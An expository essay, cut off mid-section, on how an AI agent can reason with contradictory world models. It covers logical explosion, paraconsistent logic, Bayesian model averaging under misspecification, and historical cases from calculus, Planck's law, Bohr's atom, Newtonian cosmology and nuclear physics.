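# How an AI agent should act when its best world models contradict each other

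## What goes wrong when accepted models contradict each other

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. To choose well, it needs a world model, which is whatever it uses to predict what will happen, including what would follow from each action it might take. People have world models too. A commuter uses one to predict that the bridge will be jammed at eight and that leaving at seven would avoid the jam. An agent may have several world models, and two with good records of prediction may contradict each other, so they cannot both be true. What should the agent do when a decision depends on both?

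Physicists treat a liquid as continuous matter for some purposes and as a huge collection of particles in random motion for others, an example that *Inconsistency in Empirical Sciences* (Bartolo Alegre, 2020) takes from the philosopher Kevin Davey. Suppose an agent runs a plant that filters fine grains out of a liquid. To decide how far to open a valve, it needs the continuous model to predict the pressure on the pipes and the particle model to predict how many grains the jostling molecules will push through the filter. The agent has some reason to trust both models, but they contradict each other, because a liquid that fills its pipe without gaps does not consist of separate particles.

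### How a contradiction implies everything

In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, a contradiction about the structure of liquids affects conclusions about much more than liquids. Let P be the statement that the liquid has no gaps, and let Q be any statement, for instance that opening the valve fully is safe.

1. P. The continuous model implies this.
2. Not-P. The particle model implies this.
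3. P or Q. This follows from line 1, because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its halves is true.
4. Therefore Q. Line 3 leaves two possibilities, and line 2 rules out P.

The same four lines prove any statement put in place of Q, including "opening the valve fully is not safe." Logicians use "explosion" for the rule that a contradiction implies every statement, and they call a theory "trivial" if every statement follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996, revised 2026) credits the proof to the twelfth-century logician William of Soissons, though it is now usually named after C. I. Lewis, who found it independently in the twentieth century.

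A trivial theory is worthless for prediction, since it implies every possible observation along with its opposite. It is equally worthless for planning: every action comes out as provably right and provably wrong. (An agent that may choose which model judges which action can get nearly as far without any logic, by picking the model that favours the action.)

People do not reason this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* repeats a joke by the philosopher Mark Colyvan. Early set theory contained a contradiction, so anyone could have "proved" the Riemann hypothesis from it in a couple of lines, yet nobody has claimed such a proof. Classical logic would have allowed it, but mathematicians had the good sense not to try. A program that mechanically derives whatever its rules permit has no such safeguard. Its designers also cannot count on removing every contradiction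 beforehand. Large databases pick up contradictions from typing errors and conflicting sources, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no general algorithm detects them all.

### What each way out costs

To avoid explosion, an agent has to give up something in those four lines.

The agent could stop combining premises from different models. Line 4 combines "P or Q", which rests on the continuous model, with "not-P", which rests on the particle model. If the agent draws conclusions only from sets of premises that are consistent with each other, no permitted set yields both lines, and Q does not follow. The agent still accepts both P and not-P but never uses them together. However, the valve decision requires using them together, or at least using the pressure figure and the leakage figure in the same calculation. A complete ban on combining the models blocks useful conclusions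 along with absurd ones. This is why there is interest in piecemeal use, which means using each model only for some steps or questions and passing only chosen results between them. The difficulty is deciding which results to pass.

Another possibility is to keep the premises together and give up a rule of inference. The usual candidate is disjunctive syllogism, the rule behind line 4, which infers Q from "P or Q" and "not-P". Suppose P could be both true and false. Then "P or Q" and "not-P" would both be true, but Q might still be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians in Cologne were already rejecting the rule in the late fifteenth century, and many paraconsistent logics (logics in which a contradiction does not imply everything) do without it today. The rule is hard to give up because ordinary reasoning uses it. A detective who knows that either the butler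 or the gardener did it, and then clears the butler, needs it to conclude that the gardener did it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sensibly suggests using classical logic wherever the subject matter is consistent, as it is in the detective's case, but the agent then has to know which subject matter is consistent.

The traditional advice is to give up one of the models, or enough of it to restore consistency. Davey thinks that scientists always do this. On his account, as Martínez-Ordaz (2017) reconstructs it in *Holism, Inconsistency Toleration and Inconsistencies between Theory and Observation*, scientists who find a contradiction stop trusting the part of the theory that causes it and keep using the consistent remainder. If they cannot separate the two, they abandon the theory. Martínez-Ordaz objects that the parts of an empirical theory are too closely connected for anyone to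 be sure of finding the part responsible and removing it. In the valve case, discarding either model would also lose a number the agent needs.

Davey has a better answer for liquids. He argues that a physicist need only believe that treating a liquid as continuous is good enough for some purposes and treating it as particles is good enough for others, not that either picture is literally true. These two beliefs are compatible, just as a mother who says her son is 5 feet tall does not contradict a careful doctor who measures him at 5.01 feet.

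This seems right, and it does remove the contradiction, but the agent can apply the qualifier "for certain purposes" only if it knows each model's tested range, meaning the conditions under which somebody has checked its predictions and found them good enough. If a baker has tried a bread recipe only at sea level, a kitchen high in the mountains is outside the recipe's tested range. Newtonian physics has a very wide tested range, which includes most medium-sized objects but not the large-scale structure of space and time. If the proposed valve setting would produce a flow at which nobody has checked either model, Davey's compatible beliefs give the agent no guidance about that setting.

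### Where the contradiction lies

Martínez-Ordaz adopts the logician Graham Priest's distinction between contradictions that arise between a theory and an observation, between two theories, and within a single theory. On the traditional view, as Bartolo Alegre describes it, a theory that contradicts the data is false, and at least one of two theories that contradict each other is false. A theory that contradicts itself is trivial and therefore useless.

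In practice, scientists usually keep both the theory and the observation that conflicts with it for the time being, hoping for a better theory or instrument. Newtonian gravity, for example, survived the discovery that it gave a slightly wrong figure for the slow turning of Mercury's orbit. Niels Bohr's theory of the atom is the standard example of a theory that contradicts itself. Its electrons circle the nucleus without losing energy, but the electromagnetic theory it incorporates requires them to lose it. Physicists did not take this contradiction to justify every possible claim about electrons.

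When two models contradict each other, at least one is false, but both may be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing Aristotle, gives the example of a dog, which cannot be both black and white but may be neither. Many models conflict in this way, so an agent that finds an error in one has not shown that the other is correct.

Whether a contradiction lies within one theory or between two also depends partly on how the premises are grouped. Bartolo Alegre observes that a person can believe everything in each of two mutually inconsistent theories without being committed to every statement, provided they draw no consequences from the two combined. Under classical logic, every statement follows from the combination. An engineer who loads both models into a single store of premises therefore turns a contradiction between theories into a contradiction inside one. Peter Vickers, in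 *Theory Flexibility and Inconsistency in Science*, argues that philosophers can ask and answer the important questions about inconsistency without first agreeing on what a theory is or what belongs to it. This is useful when the "theory" is simply the contents of a machine's memory.

Some conflicts come from using different units rather than from contradictory claims about the world. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because people working on it used metric and Anglo-American units in parallel. Both systems measure the same quantities, so a conversion factor would have removed the conflict. A conversion factor can't reconcile a model that treats matter as continuous with one that treats it as particles, because the two models disagree about what matter is.

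### Why this is not ordinary uncertainty

An agent that is merely unsure which of two models is true has no contradiction to resolve. A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it as evidence comes in. Suppose it gives one model a probability of 0.6, its rival 0.4, and both being true zero. If the favoured model predicts a 10 percent chance of a burst pipe and the rival predicts 30 percent, the agent's estimate is the weighted average, 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18 percent. The agent never asserts either model outright, so it avoids explosion.

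In the paradox of the preface, an author believes every claim in a book but also believes that the book contains a mistake somewhere, because books usually do. These beliefs are inconsistent because the author treats each claim as settled. Assigning probabilities to the claims instead avoids the contradiction. If the book makes 100 independent claims and each is 99 percent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37 percent, so the author can be confident in each claim and still expect an error.

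An agent should use probabilities for many purposes, but the averaging method in the example, Bayesian model averaging, suits the case in which one of the models on the list is true. Statisticians call that case M-closed, and they call the case in which the agent knows that the truth is not on its list M-open. The wider term is misspecification, which means that none of the models under consideration is correct. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, holds that the assumptions behind a Bayesian analysis are almost never exactly satisfied, and adds that more data reduces the influence of a poor starting guess but generally does not fix a wrong model. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, treats scientific discovery as generally M-open and its models as provisional approximations. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*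 (2026) puts models written by a language model in the same category.

In the M-open case, averaging tends to put nearly all the weight on one model as data accumulate. According to *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017), this is the model closest to the truth by a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, however far from the truth it still is. This can happen quickly even when one model is only slightly better. If two fixed models start at even odds and each observation multiplies the odds in favour of one of them by 1.01 on average, the odds after 1,000 observations are about 21,000 to 1. *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) describes the resulting probabilities as overconfident, even where several plausible models predict about equally well. They can also hide which model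 is better in rare conditions. If nearly all the data came from gentle flows, the model that is slightly better at gentle flows gets nearly all the weight, even for the rare violent flow, where its rival may be far better.

It is also odd to assign a probability of being true to a model known to be false. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) acknowledges this tension but reports a practical defence, which is that a mixture of wrong models can come closer to the truth than any one of them, so averaging may still improve predictions. Statisticians can also choose weights that aim directly at accuracy instead of using each model's probability of being true. Averaging helps when two models give different forecasts of the same quantity, but the valve agent takes pressure from one model and leakage from the other, so it has no competing forecasts to average.

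The hard case is an agent that relies on both models, knows that each fails somewhere, and has no better model. Physicists are often in roughly this position. On the Oxford University Press blog, Vickers (2013) describes how they make a calculation manageable by replacing an assumption that might be true with one they know is false, and then reason from it together with assumptions they believe. What they are tolerating depends on their attitude to each assumption. In *Scientific Pluralism and Inconsistency Toleration*, Šešelja (2017) insists on the same point about theories in general. Accepting a model here means calculating as though it were true, which a person can do without believing it. The contradiction may even be useful. *A Taxonomy of C-systems* imagines an investigator who asks two people whether Dick lives in Arizona. If one says yes and the other no, the investigator learns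 that one of them is wrong, which matching answers would not have revealed.

A better model may turn up later, but it may have a different ontology, meaning that it represents different kinds of things and states. A subway map's ontology, for example, contains stations and lines but no trees. When an agent switches to a model with a different ontology, it goes through an ontological shift, and a goal stated in the old terms may no longer have a clear meaning. Suppose a gardener who has been told to pull up the weeds then learns to sort plants strictly by species. No species is called "weed", so the gardener cannot carry out the instruction without deciding, or asking, which species it covers.

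### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Historical cases can show that scientists sometimes get correct results from incompatible assumptions, but they are a poor guide to how often this fails, because fewer historians study the failures. Philosophers have reconstructed some of the successes as explicit procedures. A good reconstruction shows that a rule could have produced the result, but it doesn't show that anyone followed the rule or could have written it down in advance.

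Logic can establish exactly what follows from inconsistent premises under given rules, but not which premises to trust. Working computer systems test whether such rules are practical and how much a person has to specify by hand. Decision theory covers the choice of action, and its guarantees are only as good as its assumptions about the models' errors. Whether a goal can survive an ontological shift is a separate question with its own theory, because an agent might predict well after the shift and still pursue the wrong thing.

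None of this shows how existing AI systems behave when given conflicting predictions. Finding that out takes experiments, and results from one generation of systems may not apply to the next. These results matter most to overseers (the people or institutions that check, correct or authorise what an AI system does), who have to decide how far to trust a particular system.

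## Historical cases: one derivation built on incompatible assumptions

Mathematicians and physicists have several times derived correct results from assumptions that could not all be true. Working through some of these derivations line by line shows where the assumptions contradict each other and how easily they could have produced a wrong answer.

### Early calculus: an increment that is zero and not zero

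A cart rolling down a slope has travelled x² metres after x seconds. Seventeenth-century mathematicians would find its speed at that moment by letting a tiny extra time pass, which Newton wrote as o.

1. After x + o seconds the cart has travelled (x + o)² = x² + 2xo + o² metres.
2. In the extra time it has therefore covered 2xo + o² metres.
3. Dividing by the extra time o gives an average speed of 2x + o.
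4. Since o is nothing, drop it. The speed is 2x.

The derivation correctly gives the cart's speed after 3 seconds as 6 metres per second. But line 3 divides by o, so o can't be zero there, while line 4 needs o to be zero because otherwise the answer would be 6 plus something.

Anyone free to assume at every step either that o is zero or that it is not could prove anything about numbers. If o is zero, then 1 × o = 2 × o. If o is not zero, dividing both sides by it gives 1 = 2. Mathematicians avoided this by dividing by o first, then dropping it, and not treating it as nonzero again after that.

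The philosopher George Berkeley objected to this change of assumption in *The Analyst* (1734). Line 3 follows only if o is nonzero, so anyone who later sets o to zero can no longer use line 3. Berkeley stated the rule in a heading: "An Hypothesis being destroyed, no consequence of such Hypothesis to be retained." In another heading, he insisted that the same standards of reasoning apply to symbols as to words. He did not deny that calculus gave useful and true results, but he argued that mathematicians had not justified them. He also suspected that Newton was not satisfied with the foundations either.

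The Mathematical Association of America credits Berkeley's attack with helping to prompt more rigorous work by Colin Maclaurin and the Bernoullis. Meanwhile, mathematicians went on using the method. In the nineteenth century, Augustin-Louis Cauchy and later Karl Weierstrass made the lasting repair by rebuilding calculus on limits. In their version, o is never zero. The speed is the number that 2x + o approaches as o shrinks, which means that for any tolerance, however small, the average speed stays within that tolerance of 2x once o is small enough. At 3 seconds, an o of 0.01 gives 6.01, and keeping o below a thousandth keeps the result within a thousandth of 6. Line 4 no longer sets o to zero, so Berkeley's objection no longer applies. In the 1960s, Abraham Robinson also found a consistent theory of infinitely small numbers, which is closer to what the early users of calculus seem to have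 had in mind.

For about a century after Berkeley's objection, people who knew of it relied on a method they could not justify. They could check many of its answers by geometry or against the motions of the planets. The contradiction was also easy to contain because it involved a single symbol used in a fixed order. The physicists who started quantum theory had to contain a much larger contradiction.

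### Planck's law: energy that varies smoothly and in steps

A closed oven at a steady temperature fills with radiation. Physicists of the 1890s could measure how much of its energy lay at each frequency but could not explain the result. In 1900 Max Planck found a formula that fitted the measurements, and derived it by imagining that the oven's walls contained resonators, electric charges that oscillate and exchange energy with the radiation. *The Logical Inconsistency of the Old Quantum Theory of Black Body Radiation* (Norton, 1987) separates the derivation, as physicists came to present it, into a classical part and a quantum part.

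The classical part comes from classical electrodynamics, the nineteenth-century theory of electricity, magnetism and light. It relates the energy density u of the radiation at frequency f to the average energy U of a resonator with that frequency, where c is the speed of light:

u = (8πf²/c³) × U

Planck had worked this out some years earlier on the assumption that a resonator's energy could take any value, as classical electrodynamics requires.

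The quantum part supplies U. Suppose a resonator can hold only the energies 0, q, 2q, 3q and so on. At temperature T the chance of finding it with energy nq is proportional to e^(−nq/kT), where k is a constant of nature. Averaging over all the steps gives

U = q / (e^(q/kT) − 1)

If the energy steps are tiny compared with kT, the resonator's average energy is close to kT. If each step is 5 times kT, the average falls to about 0.034 kT, because the resonator rarely gets enough energy to reach even the first step.

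One more classical result fixes the size of the steps. Wien's displacement law states that u must equal f³ multiplied by some function of f/T alone. The two formulas above satisfy this only if q is proportional to frequency, so q = hf, and measurements then give the value of h, now called Planck's constant. Putting everything together yields Planck's law:

u = (8πhf³/c³) / (e^(hf/kT) − 1)

The two formulas rest on contradictory assumptions. The first assumes that energy varies continuously, whereas the second needs it to change in steps of size hf. A physicist who applied the classical assumption throughout would set U equal to kT at every frequency and get u = 8πf²kT/c³, the Rayleigh–Jeans law. This law fits at low frequencies but is already about thirty times too large where hf is 5kT. It also gives the oven an infinite total energy, since u keeps rising with frequency. The same set of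 assumptions therefore supports two incompatible laws, one of which agrees with experiment.

Historians disagree about how much of this Planck understood in 1900. Thomas Kuhn argued that Planck believed the analysis to be thoroughly classical. Albert Einstein saw the problem clearly by 1905 and concluded that classical electrodynamics could hold only for quantities averaged over time. He therefore treated the first formula as a separate assumption, which the theory's success with averages made reasonable but did not prove. Most physicists were less careful. According to Norton, they felt free to pick results from classical electrodynamics and regarded the inconsistency as an inconvenience that somebody would eventually remove. Still, they used the two classical results above in the quantum calculation but kept out any result that explicitly asserted continuous energies, though nobody wrote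 down a rule for which results were allowed.

Removing the inconsistency took decades. In 1916 Einstein derived Planck's law from the statistics of how matter absorbs and emits radiation, but he still used Wien's displacement law, which then had only a classical derivation. In 1924 Satyendra Nath Bose obtained the factor 8πf²/c³ without classical electrodynamics by counting the possible states of particles of light. Quantum mechanics and the quantum theory of radiation then replaced all the classical assumptions. The borrowed formula was correct, although its original derivation was not valid for resonators with stepped energies.

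### Bohr's atom: an orbiting electron that does not radiate

By 1911 Ernest Rutherford's experiments had suggested that an atom consists of a tiny positive nucleus with electrons around it. Bohr's *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules* (1913) begins with a problem for this model. In classical electrodynamics an accelerating charge radiates energy, and a circling electron is always accelerating. It should therefore spiral into the nucleus, circling faster and faster and radiating far more energy than any ordinary molecular process releases, yet real atoms keep a fixed size. The frequency of the emitted light should also rise smoothly as the electron falls, but glowing hydrogen emits only certain sharp frequencies, its spectral lines.

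Either the model of the atom was false or classical electrodynamics failed inside the atom. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Bohr says that ten years earlier, physicists would have rejected the model without hesitation. Bohr instead kept it and assumed that the electron has certain orbits, called stationary states, in which it does not radiate. Ordinary mechanics describes the electron's motion within these orbits but not its jumps between them.

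In *Chunk and permeate II*, Brown and Priest (2015) set out the calculation in modern form. For hydrogen, let m be the electron's mass, e the size of its charge, v its speed, r the radius of its orbit, and ħ Planck's constant divided by 2π.

1. Electrical attraction holds the electron in a circle, so e²/r² = mv²/r.
2. The quantum condition allows only orbits in which mvr, the angular momentum, is a whole number of units of ħ. So mvr = nħ, where n is 1, 2, 3 and so on.
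3. Solving the two equations for the radius gives r = n²ħ²/(me²).
4. The kinetic energy is e²/2r and the potential energy is −e²/r. The total is E = −e²/2r, which by line 3 equals −me⁴/(2n²ħ²).
5. When the electron drops from orbit n to a lower orbit k, the atom emits light whose frequency is the lost energy divided by h. This comes to R × (1/k² − 1/n²), where R = 2π²me⁴/h³.

(For a single electron around a nucleus with Z times the charge of hydrogen's, e² becomes Ze² in lines 1, 3 and 4, so the potential energy is −Ze²/r, the total is −Ze²/2r, and the frequencies are Z² times as high.)

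The calculated radius of the smallest orbit is about 5.3 × 10⁻⁹ centimetres, roughly the size that other evidence gave for atoms. R is the Rydberg constant, written here as a frequency, though spectroscopists usually divide it by the speed of light. Bohr used the best values then available for e, m and h to calculate R as 3.1 × 10¹⁵ per second, and the measured value was 3.29 × 10¹⁵.

The calculated figure is about 6 percent too low, which Bohr attributed to errors in the constants. This was reasonable because he got m from the measured ratio of e to m, so the result depends on the fifth power of e, and a 1 percent error in e shifts it by 5 percent. Modern values of the constants give 3.29 × 10¹⁵.

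Line 5 also gives the pattern of the spectral lines. With k = 2 and n = 3, the measured R gives a frequency of 4.57 × 10¹⁴ per second, which is red light with a wavelength of about 656 nanometres, and hydrogen does emit light at that wavelength. The theory also explained why some lines were missing in the laboratory. Laboratory tubes had shown no more than 12 lines of the k = 2 series, but the light of some stars contained 33. Bohr pointed out that the diameter of an orbit grows as n². An atom in its 33rd orbit is therefore about a thousand times as wide as one in its first, and needs a gas far thinner than any in the tubes.

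In 1913, spectroscopists measured the frequency of red light indirectly. They passed the light through a grating, a plate ruled with fine parallel lines, and measured the angle at which it came out brightest. The brightest light emerges where the paths from neighbouring lines differ by one wavelength. On a grating with 600 lines per millimetre, light of 656 nanometres emerges at about 23 degrees. Calculating the wavelength from the angle means treating light as a classical wave, and as Brown and Priest point out, classical electrodynamics was the only theory that described how light interacts with such instruments. Bohr therefore needed classical electrodynamics to compare his prediction with the data, even though it implied that the atom emitting the light would collapse.

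Bohr relied on classical theory inside the derivation too. When n is very large, neighbouring orbits are almost alike, and a drop from one to the next should give light at nearly the frequency that classical theory predicts, which is the number of times per second the electron goes round. Bohr left a constant in the quantum condition undetermined and found that only one value met this requirement. For the drop from orbit 100 to orbit 99, the light's frequency is within about 1.5 percent of the rate at which the electron circles in orbit 100. There is no such agreement for the drop from orbit 2 to orbit 1, where the light has a frequency of 0.75R and the electron circles at 0.25R in the outer orbit and 2R in the inner one. Bohr used classical theory at low frequencies, where experiments supported it, to fix a constant in a theory that contradicts it elsewhere. He later developed this into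 a general method, the correspondence principle, and traced it back to this calculation in the preface to *The Theory of Spectra and Atomic Constitution*.

Bohr acknowledged the contradiction openly. He described his assumption about how atoms emit light as "in obvious contrast to the ordinary ideas of electrodynamics" but necessary to account for the facts. Heilbron (2013), in *The Mind that Created the Bohr Atom*, counts four justifications in the 1913 paper and finds them mutually contradictory. In one, an electron settling into orbit n emits n packets of light, each at half its final orbital frequency, while in another it emits a single packet at n/2 times the orbital frequency. Bohr soon dropped both accounts, which give the same total energy but describe different events.

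Rutherford wrote to Bohr that the mixture of Planck's ideas with the old mechanics was hard to picture, and asked how the frequency at which an electron vibrates could depend on where it would later stop. Einstein was more impressed, partly because of a test involving helium. Spectroscopists had attributed to hydrogen some lines that did not fit Bohr's theory. Bohr attributed them instead to helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons. According to his theory, the frequencies of these lines should be four times those of the corresponding hydrogen lines. The spectroscopists objected that the ratio was not exactly 4. Bohr replied that the calculation had treated the nucleus as fixed, when nucleus and electron both move around their common centre of gravity. Correcting for this gave a ratio of 4.00162, and the measured ratio was 4.0016. This agreement is better evidence for the theory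 than its calculated value of the Rydberg constant, because the uncertain values of e and h cancel out of the ratio.

Bohr could do all this without believing a contradiction. Brown and Priest suggest that he may have trusted classical electrodynamics for light on a large scale while regarding it as unreliable inside atoms. That view is consistent, much like Davey's view of liquids, but a physicist could not use it to decide which classical results to trust inside the atom. Bohr kept the electrical attraction and discarded the radiation, though both are part of classical electrodynamics.

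Quantum mechanics supplied a consistent account in 1925 and 1926. It kept Bohr's energy levels for hydrogen but dropped his orbits, and it gave the lowest state an angular momentum of zero instead of Bohr's ħ. So a calculation can predict the energies correctly while misdescribing the motion that is supposed to produce them. An agent that relied on Bohr's value for the angular momentum because his model predicted the spectrum correctly would have been misled.

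### Newtonian cosmology: a proof of any force one likes

Calculus, Planck's law and Bohr's atom each gave one standard answer when used in the usual way, but Newton's theory of gravity does not if space is infinite and evenly filled with matter. In *A Paradox in Newtonian Gravitation Theory*, Norton (1992) shows that two standard theorems can be used to derive any net gravitational force on a small test mass in such a universe.

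The first theorem is that a hollow spherical shell of matter exerts no net force on anything inside it. Norton proves this by drawing gravity as lines of force, which never cross and can end only at a mass. If there were a force inside the shell, symmetry would make its lines run straight towards or away from the centre, where they would all meet. There is no mass there for them to end on, so there are no lines and no force. The second theorem is that a uniform ball attracts anything outside it or on its surface as if all the ball's mass were at its centre.

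Now let the test mass be m, the density of matter ρ and the gravitational constant G.

1. Choose a force F, of any strength and in any direction.
2. Draw a ball of matter with the test mass on its surface and its centre in the chosen direction. If the ball's radius is a, its mass is (4/3)πa³ρ, and it pulls the test mass with a force of (4/3)πGmρa. Choose the radius that makes this equal to F.
3. Divide all the remaining matter in the universe into shells around the ball. The test mass is inside every shell, so no shell exerts a force on it.
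4. Add everything up. The total is F + 0 + 0 + … = F.

Doubling the radius doubles the force, and drawing the ball on the other side reverses the force. A student following normal procedure could reach an absurd result here by accident, without going through "P or Q".

The philosopher David Malament objected that the calculation gives no answer, rather than every answer, because the sum has infinitely many terms and never settles on a value. The series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … has the same problem. It seems to equal 0 if grouped as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … and 1 if grouped as 1 − (1 − 1) − (1 − 1) − …. Mathematicians now say that such a series has no sum and that regrouping its terms is not allowed. Vickers (2009), in *Was Newtonian cosmology really inconsistent?*, and Norton (1995), in *The Force of Newtonian Cosmology*, agree with Malament on this point.

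Malament is right about the mathematics, but a contradiction remains. Newton's first law implies that a body either moves steadily or is being accelerated by a definite force, so the force on it must have a definite value, even if that value is zero. But the sum of all the gravitational pulls has no value. Switching to Poisson's equation, another standard form of Newton's theory, which relates gravity to the density of matter at each place, does not help. Its simplest solutions give a definite force, but that force points towards a central location and grows with distance from it, and evenly spread matter has no centre. Vickers finds four separate inconsistencies of this kind, depending on which assumptions one combines.

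Malament's correction may not help much when someone relies on a computer. A program that adds up the pull of the shells outward from a chosen centre will return a definite force, but that force depends on the centre chosen. The program won't flag that the sum has no well-defined value unless someone has programmed it to check.

People held these assumptions for about two hundred years before anyone clearly stated the problem. When the theologian Richard Bentley asked in 1692 about gravity in an infinite universe, Newton concluded that the pulls must balance. Vickers thinks Newton may have tried the sum, found no answer, and assumed that the method had failed rather than that no answer existed. In an unpublished essay of 1684, Newton had mishandled series of this type. In the nineteenth century the mathematics was better, but hardly anyone was asking the question. Astronomers studied planets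 and individual nebulae, and Pierre-Simon Laplace, a founder of celestial mechanics, never conjectured about the structure of the universe as a whole.

Hugo von Seeliger finally raised the problem in 1895, and Carl Neumann and Lord Kelvin noticed it around the same time. Even then, not everyone saw a contradiction. Svante Arrhenius replied in 1909 that Seeliger's method could give every possible value, which he said only proved that one should not calculate that way. In the 1930s, Edward Milne and William McCrea used the ball and shells to work out how a Newtonian universe would expand, apparently without noticing that they could have derived a different result. Their equations matched those of general relativity. In 1954, David Layzer argued that the force must be zero everywhere by symmetry, and McCrea answered that a force has to exist before anyone can prove that it is zero.

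The people who did want to remove the contradiction disagreed about which assumption to change. Seeliger proposed that gravity weakens slightly faster with distance than it does under Newton's law. The difference would matter only over enormous distances and would be almost zero within the solar system, so he could not measure it reliably. Einstein considered a similar change to Poisson's equation in 1917, and Layzer preferred to assume a huge but finite amount of matter.

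Malament offers the neatest repair, which changes no observable prediction. In one solution, everything falls towards a central point r₀, with acceleration −(4/3)πGρ(r − r₀) at position r. An observer is falling too, and so can measure only how two bodies accelerate relative to each other. For bodies at r₁ and r₂, this relative acceleration is −(4/3)πGρ(r₂ − r₁), which does not depend on r₀. If only relative accelerations are real, all the choices of centre describe the same universe. Norton accepts this repair but stresses that it changes the theory, since Newton held that there is a fact about which bodies are truly accelerating.

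This case is the most worrying of the four for an agent. Scientists avoided absurd results partly because symmetry, or later relativity, gave them a good idea of what the answer should be, and partly because they rarely asked the question. A planning system that runs many unusual queries can rely less on the question rarely coming up.

### The failures that historians hear less about

All four theories gave results that later, consistent theories confirmed or explained. But historians chose to study them because they are important, and they are important largely because they worked.

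Like Bohr, his rival John William Nicholson, a mathematician at Cambridge, put electrons in rings around a nucleus and used Planck's constant. Nicholson supposed that stars contained simple elements unknown on Earth, including one with four electrons that he called nebulium. According to Heilbron, his calculations matched ten unexplained lines in the light of nebulae to 1 part in 10,000, and fourteen lines from the sun's outer atmosphere to 1 part in 1,000. He also built radium out of his invented elements and got an atomic weight of 226.8, close to the measured value of 226.4.

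Nebulium does not exist. Physicists later traced the lines to atoms of familiar elements that had lost some electrons, mostly oxygen in the nebulae and iron in the sun's atmosphere. Nicholson had been free to choose the radius of each ring, which helps explain some of the agreement, and had ignored vibrations that would have torn the rings apart. Bohr also pointed out a conflict in the physics. A ring whose frequency depends on its energy cannot emit a whole packet of light at one frequency, because the frequency changes as soon as the energy begins to leave.

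Better testing would not necessarily have exposed the mistake. Heilbron (1985) reports in *Bohr's first theories of the atom* that Nicholson predicted one of the ten nebular lines before astronomers found it. Anyone comparing the two theories early in 1913 would have found that Nicholson's agreed closely with the measured values, while Bohr's gave a constant that was 6 percent off.

In 1910, Arthur Haas, a doctoral student in Vienna, obtained exactly Bohr's radius for hydrogen from a different and mistaken model, in which the electron moves inside a ball of positive charge. Heilbron calls this a coincidence, though only a partly surprising one. The only length that can be built from h, m and e is h²/(me²), so any theory using just those constants must give that length multiplied by some plain number. Haas happened to get the right number. Two models may agree on a figure partly because the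 same constraints limit both answers, so an agent should not count their agreement as two independent confirmations.

Bohr's own later record is also mixed. Heilbron describes Bohr's habit of looking for places where a theory failed, adding a hypothesis that contradicted it, and still using the theory wherever the hypothesis gave no answer. This worked very well in 1913, but in the 1930s it led him to expect revolutions in physics where small changes to the existing theory were enough.

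Nicholson and Haas are still fairly well known, probably because their work came so close to Bohr's. Most failed attempts of this kind would have gone unpublished or uncited. If the history books record ten successes, they would look much the same whether there had been fifteen attempts or a thousand. To estimate the success rate, a historian would need to list the attempts before knowing how they turned out. For instance, the historian could take every paper on atomic structure published between 1900 and 1913 and check which ones mixed classical and quantum assumptions.

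## Historical cases: contradictory models of the same thing used side by side

Physicists gave up Bohr's mixture of classical and quantum assumptions after about a dozen years. In other fields, scientists have kept two conflicting models of the same thing for much longer, using each for different questions and sometimes using numbers from one in the other.

### The atomic nucleus as a drop and as a set of shells

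A nucleus consists of protons and neutrons, together called nucleons. In the liquid-drop model, nucleons behave like molecules in a drop of water. Each one sticks to its nearest neighbours, and surface tension keeps the drop round. In the shell model, each nucleon moves almost freely through the whole nucleus, and the others act on it only as a smooth average pull. Quantum mechanics allows it only certain energies, which come in groups called shells.

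The drop model leads to a formula for binding energy, the energy needed to pull a nucleus completely apart. Mumpower (2026), in *Nuclear fission*, gives the coefficients in MeV, the usual energy unit in nuclear physics. For Z protons and A nucleons in all, and leaving out a small term for pairing,

B = 15.5A − 16.8A^(2/3) − 0.72Z(Z − 1)/A^(1/3) − 23(A − 2Z)²/A

The first term is the attraction between neighbouring nucleons, and the second corrects for nucleons at the surface, which have fewer neighbours. The third is the electrical repulsion between protons, and the fourth lowers the total when the numbers of protons and neutrons are unequal. For uranium-238, which has 92 protons, the formula gives 3,689 − 645 − 973 − 282 = 1,789 MeV. The measured value is about 1,802 MeV.

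The liquid-drop model also explains why uranium can split. Stretching a drop enlarges its surface, which takes energy, but it also moves the protons apart, which releases energy. A small stretch takes more energy than it releases as long as twice the surface energy exceeds the electrical energy. In uranium-238, twice the surface energy is 1,290 MeV and the electrical energy is 973 MeV, so the nucleus has to get over an energy barrier before it splits. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch used the model to explain fission over Christmas 1938, within days of hearing that uranium produced barium.

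Somà (2018) points out in *From the liquid drop model to lattice QCD* that the formula's errors peak at 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126 neutrons. Together with 2, these are the magic numbers, at which a shell is full and the nucleus is unusually tightly bound. The formula treats the nucleus as a uniform drop without shells, so it can't account for this extra binding. Maria Goeppert-Mayer and Hans Jensen derived the magic numbers from the shell model in 1949.

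The shell model's success is surprising. Nucleons sit about as far apart as the range of the force between them, so one would expect them to collide constantly. Part of the explanation is that two identical nucleons cannot occupy the same quantum state. This prevents most collisions, because they would knock nucleons into states that others already fill.

Brack's *Fundamentals of the Double-Humped Fission Barrier* describes where each model fails. The drop model predicts that every stable nucleus is round, though many are elongated, and that uranium splits into equal halves, though the usual fragments have about 140 and 95 nucleons. Early calculations with it put the fission barriers of heavy elements at 9 to 15 MeV, but the measured barriers were 5.5 to 6.5 MeV. Mumpower gives roughly 6 MeV as the drop model's figure. The barrier depends on the cube of a small difference between the electrical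 and surface terms, so modest changes in the coefficients can double it. The shell model predicts the shapes of nuclei in their lowest state well. But when physicists used it for a nucleus stretched far enough to split, the total energy rose too steeply to give any reasonable barrier.

### Strutinsky's shell correction

The liquid-drop formula gives uranium's binding energy to within 1 percent, but the error is about 12 MeV, twice the height of the fission barrier. Predicting fission therefore required the shell model as well as the liquid-drop model.

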